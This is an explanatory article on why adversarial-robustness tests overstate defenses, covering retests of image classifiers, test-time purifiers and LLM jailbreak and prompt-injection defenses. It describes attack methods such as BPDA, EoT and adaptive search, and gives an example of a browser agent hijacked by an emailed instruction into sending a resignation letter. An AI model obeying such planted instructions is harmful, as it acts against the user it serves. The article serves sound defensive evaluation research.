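# Why defenses that learn online are hard to evaluate fairly against adaptive adversaries

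## What is a defense that learns online, and what does a robustness test measure?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to resist those attacks. For most defenses in the field, engineers train a model, freeze its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and put it into service. A *learning defense* changes its behaviour after deployment in response to the inputs it receives, for example by retraining on recent traffic or storing a rule after an attack succeeds. It learns "online", meaning while it is in service. Such a defense is difficult to test fairly because it may change after the tester measures it, and the tester's own attacks are among the inputs that change it.

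### The attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, mentions stop signs that a vision system classifies as speed limit signs.

Language models brought other attacks. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user gives a model to make it produce output that its developer has restricted, for instance by asking it to play a character who ignores the restrictions. A *prompt injection* places hostile instructions in text that the model processes together with its legitimate instructions. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, can be the victim of an injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a case, which the company's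 own automated attacker found. A user asks a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent follows instructions in an email planted in the inbox and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

### What the scores mean

The usual score for classifiers is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Work on language models more often reports the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attacker succeeds. The per-attempt and per-target rates can differ widely. An attacker who tries 100 prompts for one forbidden request and succeeds only with the last has a success rate of 1% per attempt and 100% per target.

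A robustness test also needs a definition of a successful attack. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compute the success rate in two ways. The first counts responses that lack an explicit refusal phrase, and the second counts responses that another language model scores at 7 or more on a ten-point scale of harmfulness. They rely mainly on the second because a defense that inserts refusal phrases into its answers can appear more robust than it is on the first.

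Neither score means much without a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and wants. It includes an *attack budget*, which limits the queries, computation, time, accounts or human effort the attacker can use. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, contrasts two attackers. One hopes to fool the face recognition at a guarded door by wearing patterned glasses, but has to walk up to the guard and risks arrest with each failed try. The other wants a fake image to pass a detector and can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one gets through. Even if both systems had the same error rate, the detector would be in much more danger.

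For small changes to an input there is an exact definition of what a tester would like to know. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, give the standard formula for *adversarial risk*, the expected loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

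Here *f* is the model, *x* is an input with correct label *y*, and *D* is the distribution that inputs come from. The perturbation δ has size at most ε, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. If *L* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the risk is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed perturbation causes an error. True robust accuracy is one minus that share.

The maximum is hard to compute. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and nobody can try every combination of small changes to them. Testers instead run an attack, which is a search for a harmful perturbation. The perturbation it finds may not be the worst one, and the loss it causes cannot exceed the maximum. The measured risk is therefore at most the true risk, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Suppose an attack causes errors on 400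 of 1,000 images. The measured robust accuracy is 60%, but the true figure for those images could be anywhere from zero to 60%, because the attack may have missed perturbations that cause errors on the other 600.

A larger sample brings an estimate of ordinary test error closer to the truth. It does not remove the bias in an estimate of error under attack, because the same weak search fails in the same way on the new images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. For example, one image-cleaning defense scored 75% in the original kind of evaluation and 0% against the paper's stronger search. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), other researchers soon refute most papers that propose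 a defense.

### Kinds of learning defense

Learning defenses differ in what changes, what triggers the change and how long it lasts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that surveys of self-modifying AI agents use a similar scheme, based on what evolves (weights, memory or tools) and when.

A *test-time defense* runs an optimisation on each input, or on the model, during prediction. Some do both, including Dent, which *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) introduced. Dent smooths the incoming images and shifts a small part of the network's parameters, in both cases to make the predictions more confident. Because it updates after the attacker's move, a perturbation computed against its previous state is already out of date. Wang and colleagues call this the "last move advantage".

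Permanently retraining the weights is slower. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates its guardrail, a small model that screens a larger model's inputs and outputs. For each new threat, software agents write about 4,000 training examples, retrain the guardrail and return it to production within 16 to 24 hours. OpenAI also retrains its browser agent repeatedly, but the attacks that led to the update it describes came from its own automated attacker, not from users.

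A *moving-target defense* regularly replaces or reshuffles its models so that the attacker never faces the same one for long. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) generates a pool of models by perturbing and retraining copies of one base model, answers each query with the most confident suitable model, and replaces the whole pool at intervals.

A *query monitor* stores past queries and does not change the classifier. An attacker who sees only the outputs has to send many near-copies of one image, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, measure how similar each new query is to earlier ones from the same account. Innocent users can also send near-copies. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a surveillance camera. Blocking those stills would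 be a *false refusal*, which is when the defense blocks a legitimate request. Neither robust accuracy nor attack success rate counts false refusals.

Rule libraries are common in recent work on language models. Hu and Hooi's system starts with an empty library and adds rules without changing the model's weights. Each rule describes the trick an attacker used, such as nested role-play or a request disguised as code, but leaves out the harmful topic so that one rule can cover many attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) stores prompts that its input check missed and its output check caught, and it also periodically searches for new research on jailbreaks.

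| What changes | Example | Trigger | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and some weights | Wang and colleagues | Every batch of inputs | Until the next batch |
| Weights | Ming and colleagues | A failure that staff have confirmed | Carries over into later versions |
| Model pool | Amich and colleagues | A set number of queries | Until the next swap |
| Query memory | Chen and colleagues | Every query; a close match can bring a ban | A set time or number of queries |
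| Rule library | Hu and Hooi | A harmful response that the system's judge detects | Across users' interactions, with a cap on rules per type of attack |

The model pool is a borderline case, since its replacement depends on how many queries arrive and not on what they contain.

How to test a defense depends on whether what it learns persists between batches. A tester can evaluate dent one batch at a time because nothing carries over. A rule library's score depends on what the library held at the start and the order of the inputs, so the tester has to state both. Hu and Hooi start with an empty memory, stream the prompts in a fixed order, and count early attack successes as failures of the defense.

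What triggers learning matters just as much, because a defense cannot learn from an attack that doesn't trigger an update. In Hu and Hooi's system, an input that the classifier labels benign never produces a rule, even if the response was harmful. A clever attacker would look for such inputs, but a suite of familiar jailbreaks may contain few of them.

### The argument for models that change

The case for such defenses usually starts from Goodfellow's article. Most machine learning assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed. An attacker breaks the "identically distributed" assumption by supplying inputs from a different distribution, such as slightly altered photographs, and most research on adversarial examples concerns this problem. Goodfellow argued that the independence assumption fails too, because an attacker can choose later inputs based on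 earlier results.

The attack that demonstrates this needs no altered images. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the model misclassifies one, then submits that image again and again. If the model's ordinary error rate is *r*, the first mistake takes 1/*r* tries on average, and over *m* inputs the error rate under attack is roughly

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

With a 2% error rate and 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 50 tries and then succeeds every time, for a total error rate above 99%. Better training helps little. To hold the attacker to 5% over the same 10,000 inputs, the ordinary error rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, and adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) generally doesn't change that rate or raises it. Randomizing the predictions helps somewhat, but the attacker can look for an image the model gets wrong more than half the time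 and repeat it.

Goodfellow countered this attack with a deliberately crude learning defense. The model memorises every input and declines to answer when one comes back. Repetition then gains the attacker nothing, and the error rate stays at or below *r*. No fixed model can match that unless it makes no mistakes. But the model also declines when two people ask about the same legitimate email, and an attacker can get around the defense by adding a little noise to each copy. The defense also fails if the attacker has a private copy of the model, finds 10,000 different mistakes offline and submits each one once. Goodfellow hoped for something better in a case he called "white fading to black box", where the attacker knows the model completely at one moment and unpredictable updates then make that knowledge outdated.

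The argument is sound but limited in scope. It shows that an attacker can defeat a fixed model through repetition when any mistake will do. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer must search for much longer, and in speech recognition, where the possible outputs are whole sentences, the simple version of the attack hardly works even on an undefended model. The argument also does not show that any particular changing model is safe. Goodfellow presented no experimental results, and he expected change to be necessary but not sufficient. He thought it would probably be combined with limits on access and the option of declining to answer.

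He also warned that training is kept separate from service because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model. Engineers can evaluate a fixed model carefully before deploying it, but they cannot yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing reliable updates. A good score for a learning defense therefore covers only the versions that existed during the test, and applying it to later versions is extrapolation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly cautions that when guardrails update themselves, better detection now does not settle whether later training inputs and deployments will be safe.

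### Two errors in opposite directions

The simplest way to test a learning defense is to replay a *static attack suite*, a set of attacks that the tester fixes before running the defense and does not change in response to it. This tends to overstate robustness because nobody optimised the attacks against this defense, so the measured accuracy may be far above the true accuracy. Learning can distort the result further. If the suite contains many variants of one trick, the early variants train the defense to handle the later ones, and the score improves during the test. A real attacker would notice the refusals and try something else. This would be an *adaptive attack*, one designed or optimised using knowledge of the defense or feedback from it.

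Testers can instead take a *frozen copy*, a snapshot of the defense with its updates switched off, and attack it for as long as they like. This addresses the weak search but disables the part of the defense that was supposed to help. Chen and colleagues point out that a query monitor is not feasible when the attacker holds the model, because the defender cannot observe offline computation. An unlimited attack on a frozen classifier therefore doesn't measure the monitor's effect, however many accounts it would have shut down in deployment. *Membrane* (2026) tested one safety memory with learning on and off and found the frozen version weaker.

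Still, a test on a frozen copy can understate or overstate the deployed system's robustness, depending on whether the updates help or do damage. The upper bound from the risk formula applies to one fixed *f*. A learning defense is a series of models, each of which depends on the inputs before it, and a result for one model does not bound the others in either direction. Offline attacks can also be realistic. In Goodfellow's example, anyone who can buy the same commercial face recognition system can search it for weaknesses at home before approaching the door.

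In a *live test*, the attacker and the defense both keep changing while the tester records the results. This is closer to real use, but the score depends on how fast each side is allowed to change, which the tester has to choose.

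## Why did tests of fixed defenses so often overstate their robustness?

Researchers learned much of what they know about testing defenses from mistakes they made with fixed ones. Between 2017 and 2025, a small group of researchers repeatedly attacked published defenses more carefully than the original papers had, and measured much lower robustness. Nicholas Carlini was an author of all the main retests. Because a fixed defense doesn't change during testing, the inflated scores came from weak attacks in the original papers.

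### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject such inputs instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They simulated one attacker who did not know that a detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but not the resulting parameters.

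Six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported against the attacker who was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger search. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial images that two simple methods produced. It caught 81% of those the stronger search produced, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. None of the ten withstood the attacker with full knowledge of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

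A test can overstate a defense's robustness if the attack uses a poorly chosen loss function. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense needs a loss that favors inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. One detector ran the classifier many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and rejected an image if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They attributed the failure to a loss whose value varied too much in scale for the search to make progress. They then used a loss that favored images that got the same wrong answer under many random settings, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

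The random detector was still the best of the ten. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, although they were still invisible to people. Another detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels there are almost always exactly zero, which let it pick up the faint marks that attacks left on them. On CIFAR-10 it found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

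### Obfuscated gradients

Many attacks on image classifiers use *projected gradient descent*. The gradient of the loss indicates how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker starts from the original image and repeatedly takes a small step that raises it:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{normalize}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

α is the step size, "normalize" gives every step the same length, and "Proj" moves the image back inside the allowed range if the step took it outside. The attacker may repeat this step 1,000 times.

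A gradient-based attack fails when the gradient is missing or misleading, and a defense can cause that without removing a single adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, for this effect. All nine had been presented as robust against an attacker with full knowledge, though without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on such obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, each time within the defense's original threat model.

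Two of the tools from that study are now standard. *Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) deals with defenses that pass the image through a step *g* with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, before the classifier *f* sees it. The attacker runs the whole defense normally to get its output, but substitutes a similar, smoother function for *g* when computing the gradient. If *g* barely changes the image, the attacker can treat it as doing nothing at all:

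$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds an adversarial example. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical ones before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy and dismissed an attack on the complete system as too difficult to compute. BPDA made that attack possible and cut the figure to 9%.

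*Expectation over transformation* (EoT) deals with randomness. If a defense applies a random transformation *t* to every input, the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. At each step the attacker therefore averages the gradient over *k* separate draws, numbered *j* = 1 to *k*:

$$\text{average gradient} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f\big(t_j(x)\big)$$

The ICLR paper "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed a defense that randomly resized and padded each image. It reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested and called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation (EoT), an attack that averages gradients over sampled random choices, reduced the accuracy to zero.

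Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that a tester can check for. Two examples are an attacker who sees only the outputs doing better than one who sees the whole model, and an attack failing even with no limit on how much it can change the input. A defense that re-encoded pixel values showed the first symptom. It kept 80% accuracy in its original full-knowledge test, but adversarial images made for a different model lowered that to 67%. An attack using BPDA lowered it to 30%. Adversarial training without the re-encoding gave about 50%, so adding the re-encoding had made the model weaker.

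### Defenses that had passed adaptive tests

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a set of principles and a checklist. They called robustness a negative goal, because a defense works only if no attack within the threat model can beat it. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against earlier defenses. The attacker should also know how the defense works. The defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random choices for each prediction can meet both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract it.

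*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that the share of new defenses whose original evaluations included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. Almost all had been published with an adaptive test, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

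The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. One defense kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network, which made its predictions change abruptly and left no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the input, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. Another defense combined four loss terms, several models, randomness and a detection step. The original attack targeted all the parts together and failed. Only one of the four terms had much influence on the answer, and an attack on that term, adjusted to evade the detection step, reduced accuracy to 1%.

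Some of the original tests used a loss function that poorly represented the attacker's goal, so even an input that maximised it might not fool the model. More computing power could not have fixed this. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein nevertheless automated much of the work in the same year. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts it as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth tries random square patches and uses only the model's outputs, so obfuscated gradients do not stop it. The tester has no settings to tune, which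 removes one common source of error.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and other researchers started in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes defenses that make random choices during prediction and defenses that run an optimisation for each input. A standard attack can fail against either for reasons unrelated to robustness. When a defense makes random choices, the gradient from one run misleads the attack's search, and a change to the input that fools the classifier once may not fool it again. When a defense runs an optimisation loop, the gradient takes a great deal of computation to obtain or can't be computed reliably. Including these defenses would reward obfuscated gradients with higher rankings.

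The rule is reasonable, but it leaves test-time defenses without a standard score. Researchers who retested them had to design attacks for each one. AutoAttack also relies on the model staying the same between queries, which is not true of learning defenses in general.

### Language models

Testing became harder as research moved to language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the new problems with the older one of changing each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 to cause a wrong label. Jailbreaks lack the clear goal and clear limit of that older problem, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and the attacker can write any text. It also isn't obvious what should count as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied, the output will contain harmful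 text but reveal nothing about the model's weaknesses.

Scoring is also harder because researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack can fool the judge along with the defense. A defense can also filter its answers with a model similar to the judge. If it uses the same model, the test will score it as perfectly safe by definition. Many important models run on company servers and change without notice, so a second laboratory cannot be sure it is testing the same system.

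Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that jailbreaks may be the simpler problem, because the defense only has to prevent certain behaviour, while an image classifier has to classify every image correctly. Later the same year, the largest retest of language-model defenses gave that view little support.

In that retest, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. All their attacks follow one loop: propose a prompt, score the result, select the best candidates and update the search. They ran it in four ways:

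- **Gradient:** the attack uses the model's gradients to choose which pieces of text to replace. They found this unreliable for text and used it on only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model proposes attacks and sees how the defended system responds, and training rewards it for better ones.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each target.
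- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. Except for Data Sentinel, the figures are success rates per target.

| How the defense works | Defense | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% or more |
| Adds an optimised safety prompt | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
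| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filters inputs with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more |
| Filters inputs with a separate detector | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
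| Runs the model twice and compares its actions | MELON | Search | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign had a rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted instructions while using tools to do office tasks. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know the defense was there, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

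The results depend on both the underlying model and the defense. The figures for the filters come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 49% of targets against PIGuard and 47% against Spotlighting. The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the search succeeded on 75% of targets when the model was undefended. A static attack suite therefore could not have shown whether any defense helped. PIGuard was relatively strong, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

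Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Such defenses suit only some tasks, but planted instructions would have been certain to fail against them in most of the scenarios tested. The result is strong evidence about the four approaches they tested, but it does not show that every possible defense fails.

The human competitors beat every defense they faced. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

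In one MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defense. This difference hardly matters for a fixed defense, because the attacker can keep trying. It could matter a lot if the defense learned from every failed attempt or closed the account that made it. These rates are rough, however. In most PromptGuard challenges, submissions succeeded more often with the defense than without it.

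*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on smaller models. For each of seven existing defenses, it compared the highest success rate of any fixed attack with the highest of any of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average across defenses rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points, so the average gap over the two models was 15.8 points.

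Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones, which needed far more resources, ran on 40 that the researchers had picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Comparing each defense with the undefended model on the same cases avoids this problem. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard cut the average success rate of the fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. It gave no benefit against the adaptive attacks, which succeeded 32.1% of the time on average without it and 33.8% with it. MetaSecAlign still reduced the adaptive attacks' average success rate from 32.1% to 12.5%.

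### Why the errors kept coming back

The most common error was to test a defense with an attack that wasn't designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues found that authors often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. They suspected this was partly because attack papers usually presented only the final successful attack, leaving out the failed attempts and the reasoning behind it. Nasr and colleagues saw the same habit in work on language models, where authors ran GCG, a general method that searches for text to add to a prompt, without modifying the published version.

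Small attack budgets also made defenses look more robust than they were. One ICLR 2018 defense, which randomly switched off parts of the network, had been tested with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten random draws at each, and reduced the defense's accuracy to zero. Computation is a more serious obstacle when testing language models. The GCG attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

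Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much work that takes. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in a day. This standard is sensible for a fixed defense, which an attacker can study for as long as necessary. But a defense that changes every few hours is meant to make that day's work useless, and a test that ignores time cannot measure whether it succeeds.

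Finally, most authors tested their own defenses. Carlini and colleagues warned that after months spent building a defense, it is easy to believe in it when the first attacks fail, and that is when authors must try hardest to break it. Peer review did not catch the problem, since leading conferences had accepted all nine of the 2018 defenses and all thirteen of the 2020 ones. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind the thirteen defenses about their retests, all but one replied, and all that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

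Authors can test their own defenses well. One of the two ICLR 2018 defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients was a form of adversarial training. Its authors had already run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues later recommended, and its claims held up. He and colleagues also tested their own defense, RETA, which trains an agent to check each action against the user's request. The six adaptive attacks succeeded in seven of 240 runs (2.9%) on Qwen3-4B, which is much better evidence than a score on fixed attacks. But He and colleagues chose and configured the attacks themselves, and at least one of them used a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to write the attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues searched with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Until outsiders attack RETA with more resources, 2.9% is a lower limit on its vulnerability.

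## What happened when defenses that adapt to each input were retested?

Test-time defenses had no standard score, so each paper used its own tests. In 2022 Croce and colleagues retested nine of these defenses, six of which had appeared at major conferences. All nine scored lower than reported, and none was clearly better than a good model that stays fixed.

Each defense starts from an ordinary trained classifier, the *static model*. Seven of the nine purify the input, altering the image to remove any perturbation before the static model classifies it. The other two adapt the model by changing its internal activations during prediction. Croce and colleagues left out defenses such as Dent and RMC that adapt to several inputs jointly. Their attacker knew every parameter and that the optimisation was running, but could not see the state of the random number generator. The table gives robust accuracy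 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Defense | What it does during prediction | Reported | Retested | Static model alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Adapts the model: a layer solves a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Adapts the model: adds corrections to each layer | 34.5%* | 5.6%* | 0.0%* | 59× |
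| HD | Purifies: raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Purifies: raises confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP | Purifies: makes two altered copies get the same answer | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Purifies: makes a second network rate the image as clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | Purifies: similar, with ten steps | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
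| Contrastive reversal | Purifies: restores structure found in natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | Purifies: adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

*Closed-loop control was tested with a smaller perturbation limit of 2/255. Its paper reported 50%, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated the paper's test.

The most important comparison is between each defense and its static model. Five of the defenses used models that adversarial training had already made robust, and none improved on its static model. Some of the losses were small. SODEF lost 1.7 points, or 17 images out of 1,000, so it is safer to say it was no better than to say it was worse. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is harder to dismiss. The other four defenses started from models with almost no robustness. Only ADP added much, and the 33.7% it reached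 was still far below what adversarial training alone achieves.

### Why the original tests missed this

Most of the original tests used transferred attacks. The tester searched for a perturbation that fooled the static model, then submitted the perturbed image to the complete defense. The search did not include the defense's purification or adaptation, so a modest change to the image during those steps can undo the perturbation.

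A default setting in AutoAttack made some of these tests even weaker. AutoAttack returns the original image if the static model already misclassifies it, or if the search finds no perturbation that works. This doesn't affect the static model's own score, but in a transfer test the tester passes those original images to the defense as if they were attacks. SODEF's static model withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the images transferred to SODEF were unmodified. AutoAttack also stops changing an image once the static model misclassifies it, so many of the successful attacks are only just past that model's decision boundary.

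Croce and colleagues kept every perturbation, including the unsuccessful ones, and made each as strong as they could. This lowered SODEF's accuracy from 60.9% under transferred AutoAttack to 52.2%. AutoAttack discards unsuccessful perturbations by default, which also explained why it had seemed weaker in the contrastive reversal paper (67.79% accuracy) than a plain 50-step gradient attack (64.64%), although it is the stronger method.

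The closed-loop control paper argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradient of its optimisation loop was too hard to compute. The defense ends by adding its finished corrections to the activations, so Croce and colleagues treated those corrections as constants and took the gradient of the final pass alone. With the original 20-step attack, this lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger search lowered it to 5.6%.

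SOAP runs five purification steps at each of eleven strengths and keeps the best result. Its paper had found a single-step attack stronger than a multi-step one, which usually means the multi-step attack is broken. The retest averaged the gradients at the intermediate images from purification to push them all towards a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 51.02% to 3.7%.

The original evaluation of ADP did average over randomness, but it also used BPDA to treat purification as a step that does nothing. This approximation was unnecessary because every operation in ADP has a usable gradient. Croce and colleagues computed the gradient directly, averaged it over 200 random draws and reached 33.7% in only ten attack steps.

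### A defense that could not have worked

The anti-adversary defense shows most clearly how a test can report robustness that does not exist. Given an image *x*, it first asks the static model *f* for a label, and then looks for a nearby image *x′* on which the model is more confident of that same label:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k f_k(x), \qquad x' = \arg\min_{z} L\big(f(z),\hat y\big)$$

The defense takes two gradient steps towards *x′*, which raise the model's confidence in its first label, and classifies the result. This is meant to cancel attacks, which lower the model's confidence. But if the attacker has pushed the image across the decision boundary, the first label is wrong and the defense makes the model more confident in it. If the image is still on the correct side, the first label was already right. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defended model therefore gives the same label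 as the static model on every input, so the same perturbations fool both.

The paper nevertheless reported 79.2%, because its attacks used gradients or confidence scores. The defense makes the model very confident almost everywhere, so the loss is nearly flat and provides little information for those attacks to use.

RayS, an attack that sees only the final label, does not depend on the model's confidence. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced the accuracy of both the defended model and the static model to 66.6%. Perturbations computed on the static model reduced both to 63.7%. The original paper had noted that such a transfer would get around the defense. It had also reported label-only attacks, which left both models at 86.0%, close to their 88.0% accuracy on clean images. The equal scores suggested that the defense did nothing, but those attacks were too weak to confirm it.

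### Six recommendations

Croce and colleagues found no single attack that was best against all nine defenses. They proposed six steps instead:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other models, and include the perturbations that failed. A perturbation that doesn't fool the static model may still fool the defense, while a clean image tests nothing.
2. Run several attacks that see only scores or only labels, and compare the result with the static model's. A defense that merely hides gradients will show no advantage.
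3. Attack the complete defense with strong gradient methods, several loss functions and restarts. Many test-time defenses have usable gradients even when their authors assume otherwise.
4. If those gradients vanish or do not exist, try several approximations to them, including ones that use the intermediate steps. The usual shortcut of ignoring the optimisation gets weaker as the number of steps grows.
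5. Average over any randomness, or fix the random seed at each attack step, so that changing draws do not mislead the search.
6. Always build an attack for the particular defense, and check that it beats the non-adaptive ones. If it does not, as in the contrastive reversal and AID-purifier papers, the adaptive attack is probably faulty.

They also asked researchers to report gains in robustness against the extra computation they need.

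### Purification with diffusion models

DiffPure, a new kind of purifier, appeared in the same year. It uses a *diffusion model*, a generative model that learns to remove random noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure adds enough noise to an incoming image to drown out a small perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that has 0% on its own.

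Attacking the complete system requires the gradient through about 100 denoising steps, and storing every intermediate calculation takes too much memory. The DiffPure paper used the *adjoint method*, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient but is only as accurate as its numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed the gradient through a process with fewer denoising steps and then attacked the full defense. Accuracy fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under the same attack using the adjoint method.

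Later testers used *checkpointing*, which computes the exact gradient but stores only the image after each step, recomputing the rest when the gradient calculation reaches that step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this kept memory use constant regardless of the number of steps and roughly doubled the running time.

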